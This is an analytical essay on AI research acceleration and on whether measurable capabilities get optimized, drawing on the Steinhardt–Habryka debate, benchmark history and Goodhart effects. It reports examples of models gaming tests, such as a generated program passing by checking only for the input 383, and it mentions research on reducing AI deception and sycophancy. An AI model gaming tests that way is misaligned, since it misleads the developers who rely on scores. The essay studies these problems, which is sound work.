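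Another participant accepted that AI was accelerating research, but thought the effect so far was only a few percent, too small to distinguish from zero in the data. He expected it to become large if trends continued. The situation he described matches the invented table around year three, and a trend line for total progress could not have shown whether he or Steinhardt was right.

More direct evidence came in late 2026, when METR examined research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, who had doubted the threefold figure for engineers in 2025, now expects AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research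 staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the historical rate is the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. That period already includes reasoning models and some help from AI, so a comparison with earlier years might show a larger change. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Steinhardt had heard about waits for experiments.

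Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But even the low end of METR's range makes it hard to treat training and adaptation as two separate curves. An agent that works out a better training method during use, with its own parameters fixed, makes the next round of training more productive. The next model may then be better at finding such methods. This loop could speed up take-off while training still accounted for most of the measured progress, so someone waiting for Inner Adaptation to overtake training could miss the speed-up.

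## Does a capability that can be measured get optimized?

A good measure of Inner Adaptation might help people anticipate a fast take-off, but developers could also try to raise their scores on it. How much that matters depends on the common claim that "what can be measured can be improved". The newsletter's summary of Steinhardt's 2021 post does not attribute this claim to him, and people who repeat it can mean quite different things.

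People who say that measurable capabilities get optimized may mean only that measurement helps, which Steinhardt clearly believes. In *Measuring and Forecasting Risks from AI*, he writes that ImageNet and later datasets spurred important progress. He also expects that producing concrete examples of deception or reward hacking would be the first step toward reducing them, though he doesn't think measurement is a panacea.

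They may mean that nothing improves without measurement. "If you cannot measure it, you cannot improve it" is usually attributed to Lord Kelvin, but it is a loose paraphrase. In 1883 he said that knowledge without numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind", which is about understanding rather than improvement. Capabilities also improve without anyone aiming at them, as GPT-3's ability to translate from a few examples did.

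Or they may mean that a reliable measure is enough to make a capability improve quickly. This version matters most for take-off speed. Steinhardt came closest to claiming this in early 2022, in an argument with Habryka on LessWrong.

### The argument with Habryka

The discussion concerned AI systems that propose plans, few of which are good. Posting as jsteinhardt, Steinhardt asked why it should matter whether 1% of the plans are good or only 0.00000001%. Anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can attach an optimizer and let it search. In bits of selection, the two cases are closer than they look:

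log₂(10²) ≈ 7 bits, log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33 bits.

Habryka asked how this would work if judging each plan took ten hours of thought. At one success in 10⁸ plans, finding a good one would take a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Steinhardt's percentage is actually one in 10¹⁰, which raises the time to about 11 million years.

He also doubted that training can build on rare successes. A Go program that beats an expert system once in 100,000 games probably got lucky, and training it on those wins may not teach it to win half the time. Similarly, getting one right answer in a billion attempts doesn't mean that one attempt will ever be enough.

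Steinhardt replied that a judge can provide more than a pass or a fail. His example was a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices were enough to teach the robot. If the person had only approved finished backflips, the robot would have had almost nothing to learn from, because it would hardly ever have done one by chance. A judge can also point out which part of a plan is bad, and a capable AI might learn to predict people's judgments.

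The difference is easy to calculate. If a plan passes with probability p, the average information in a verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When p is one half, this is a full bit. When p is 10⁻¹⁰, it is about 3.5 billionths of a bit, because the verdict is almost always the expected "no". Comparing two plans that are equally likely to be better also gives a full bit. In the ideal case, 34 comparisons would pick out one plan in 10¹⁰. At ten hours each, they would take 340 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

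This assumes that the judge never errs, that every comparison halves the remaining possibilities, and that the optimizer can go straight to the better half. Steinhardt called 33 bits far too optimistic and gave a 50% chance that the number needed was between 1,000 and 100,000. At ten hours per bit, that is 5 to 500 years of full-time work, which a large organization could divide among its staff. Habryka accepted that comparisons help, but still doubted that they would yield even 33 bits in a reasonable time.

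Another commenter, JBlack, asked about the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one bad plan in a million. If one plan in 10¹⁰ is good, the judge will pass about 10,000 bad plans for every good one. A judge who wrongly passes a fraction ε of bad plans can supply at most log₂(1/ε) bits of selection, or about 20 bits here. Steinhardt answered that people can check again and combine several sources of information. JBlack replied that the checks are not independent. Two judges of this quality can supply about 40 bits if their mistakes are independent, but only about 20 if they make the same mistakes.

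Habryka's clearest counterexample was reversing a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits. Checking whether a file gives a particular string takes a fraction of a second, but the designers of a good hash function try to ensure that finding such a file requires trying an astronomical number of them. Comparing files doesn't help, because one that gives a nearly correct string is no closer to the answer than any other.

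Steinhardt then clarified that his claim covered most problems that come up in machine learning, not every problem. For those, he wrote, "once you can distinguish good answers you can find good answers", given some engineering work. His reason was that the usual training methods work in practice, even on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Anyone who relied on worst-case theory would have expected neural networks to fail.

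Habryka still thought that, for most real problems, success is easier to recognize than to achieve. His examples were building a self-driving car that doesn't crash, an AI that writes a novel as good as Harry Potter, and an AI that breaks into a computer. The novel is a poor example, since about a dozen publishers turned Harry Potter down. AI systems can now break into computer networks, and Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers. But Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public only in 2020, so progress was slow even though crashes were a clear measure from the start.

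### MATH and MMLU

Steinhardt helped create two of the best test cases. MMLU (2020) has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 got 44% of them right, while random guessing would get 25%. MATH (2021) has 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, and the best model in the original paper solved 6.9%. In that paper, Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and their co-authors warned that if the trend continued, making models bigger would not be a practical way to reach high scores.

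Steinhardt then paid professional forecasters to predict future scores. According to Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #165* (2021), two of the six forecasts in the project implied faster progress than he had expected, and he changed his mind accordingly. One of the surprises was a forecast that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2025. They passed it in 2022. His comparison of the forecasts with the results that summer covered four tests:

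| Test | Forecast for 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Labeling images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

By 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on MATH and 92% on MMLU. Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, so there is little room for scores to rise, and developers now mostly report results on harder tests.

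The bottom row of the table is the most useful evidence that measuring a capability isn't enough to get it optimized. In this test, someone makes tiny changes to a picture's pixels to trick the model into mislabeling it. The score is precise, and researchers had competed on a public leaderboard for years. Yet in 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set a record score of only about 74%, more than ten years after researchers discovered such attacks.

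The jump on MATH did not come from an ability to check answers either. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the problems. Google trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and the resulting model, Minerva, solved 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from having Minerva answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer. Neither step required anyone to know which answers were right. Researchers could see from the benchmark that these methods worked, but it did not supply the text or the computing power.

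Size alone doesn't explain the progress either, as PaLM's score shows. Larger models even did worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, which the Alignment Newsletter Podcast described in the same episode. Its questions can lead models to repeat common human errors. The best result, from GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, was 58% truthful answers, against 94% for people. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the test before training on human feedback, but much better afterward. That training relies on people's comparisons of answers, as Steinhardt recommended to Habryka.

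The choice of tasks is a harder problem, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for abilities they think are within reach, and a benchmark on which nobody makes progress attracts little attention. In a June 2021 episode of Imbue's podcast, *Episode 12 Jacob Steinhardt UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt described vision tasks as "falling like flies" and doubted that any had survived for more than a year. The altered images had survived longer than that, but people are less likely to remember such a test when they talk about progress.

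Steinhardt later suggested that, because forecasts had underestimated the speed of AI progress, people should also expect human-level AI sooner. Eli Lifland replied in a comment that an earlier analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasts overestimated progress. A fair test of whether measuring an ability makes it improve faster would build measures for a random half of a list of abilities and compare the two halves' progress, but nobody seems to have tried this.

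### Answers that a computer can check

Developers have since used checkable answers directly in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to reason this way. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct answer or runs the model's code on tests. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 71%.

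The method supports Steinhardt's view, but it shows where Habryka's objection applies. If all attempts at a problem fail, they score the same, and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model succeeds 15% of the time, sixteen attempts have a 93% chance of including at least one success. When it succeeds once in 10⁸ attempts, that chance is about one in six million. A good checker is therefore most useful once a model can already solve some of the problems. MATH suited this kind of training because its problems range from easy to very hard.

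Researchers disagree about how far such training can take a model beyond its existing abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given a great many attempts. This suggests that training mostly made rare answers common. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer on more varied problems, and it solved some that the original model had failed no matter how many times it tried.

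METR found in November 2026 that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that measurement is not all that matters. Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over, or developers may have found other ways to teach the skills that are hard to score.

### Research as a test case

Two studies from August 2026 come close to a direct comparison. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try a change, see the score and try again, which is the situation Steinhardt had in mind.

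Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested how well models judge proposals for safety research, a skill that offers no such quick feedback. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, models had to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, from November, reran the test on newer models. They scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

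TASTE shows that research judgment can be measured, but an optimizer can learn less from that measure, and more slowly, than from checks on arithmetic answers. If people agree with the experts' choices 77% of the time, one person's choice gives at most about 0.22 bits of information about what the experts would say. A computer can check millions of arithmetic answers a day with almost no mistakes.

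The sample is also small. Sixty percent of 92 pairs is 55, and someone flipping a coin would get at least that many right about one time in 25. This was the best score among the models tested, which makes it more likely than the others to be partly luck. The apparent decline between August and November may be mostly noise.

### When the score becomes the target

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to get less than the estimate, because picking this way favors options whose value was overestimated. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* calls this the optimizer's curse. Goodhart's law is the broader tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. For example, a school might pursue test scores at the expense of learning.

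The optimizer's curse alone need not stop progress. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and the measure adds an equally large random error. If someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers, it appears on average to be about 4.6 standard deviations better than a typical answer. It is really about 2.3 better, which is still a large gain. With a perfect measure, they would have picked an answer about 3.2 better.

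Errors do more damage when an optimizer can find them. In 2021, Jacob Austin, Augustus Odena and colleagues had language models write 80 short programs for each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any of the 80 passed its tests. When they wrote more thorough tests for 50 problems, about 12% of the supposed solutions failed. One problem asked for a program to recognize Woodall numbers, a kind of integer. Only one of its tests used a Woodall number, 383, so a model's program passed by checking only whether the input was 383.

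A score can also come to measure something different without any cheating. In the comments on Steinhardt's forecasts, Hendrycks objected to counting MATH results from models with a calculator. A program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers and keeping the one that works, so with a calculator the test would mostly measure the ability to write a short script.

Even so, heavy use of a benchmark does not always ruin it. Researchers have tuned models on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled pictures, for many years. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that popular models still rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet.

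SWE-bench Verified held up less well. It consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its changes to the code satisfy the project's tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after people screened the problems for fairness. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of them, and by the end of 2025 the best models solved about 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

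Because of these two faults, a model that remembers a solution gets credit for skill it may not have, and a model that writes its own correct solution can fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could mean only that a model had memorized the answers that faulty tests accepted. Models had certainly become better at programming, but developers needed a new way to measure that ability if they wanted to keep improving it.
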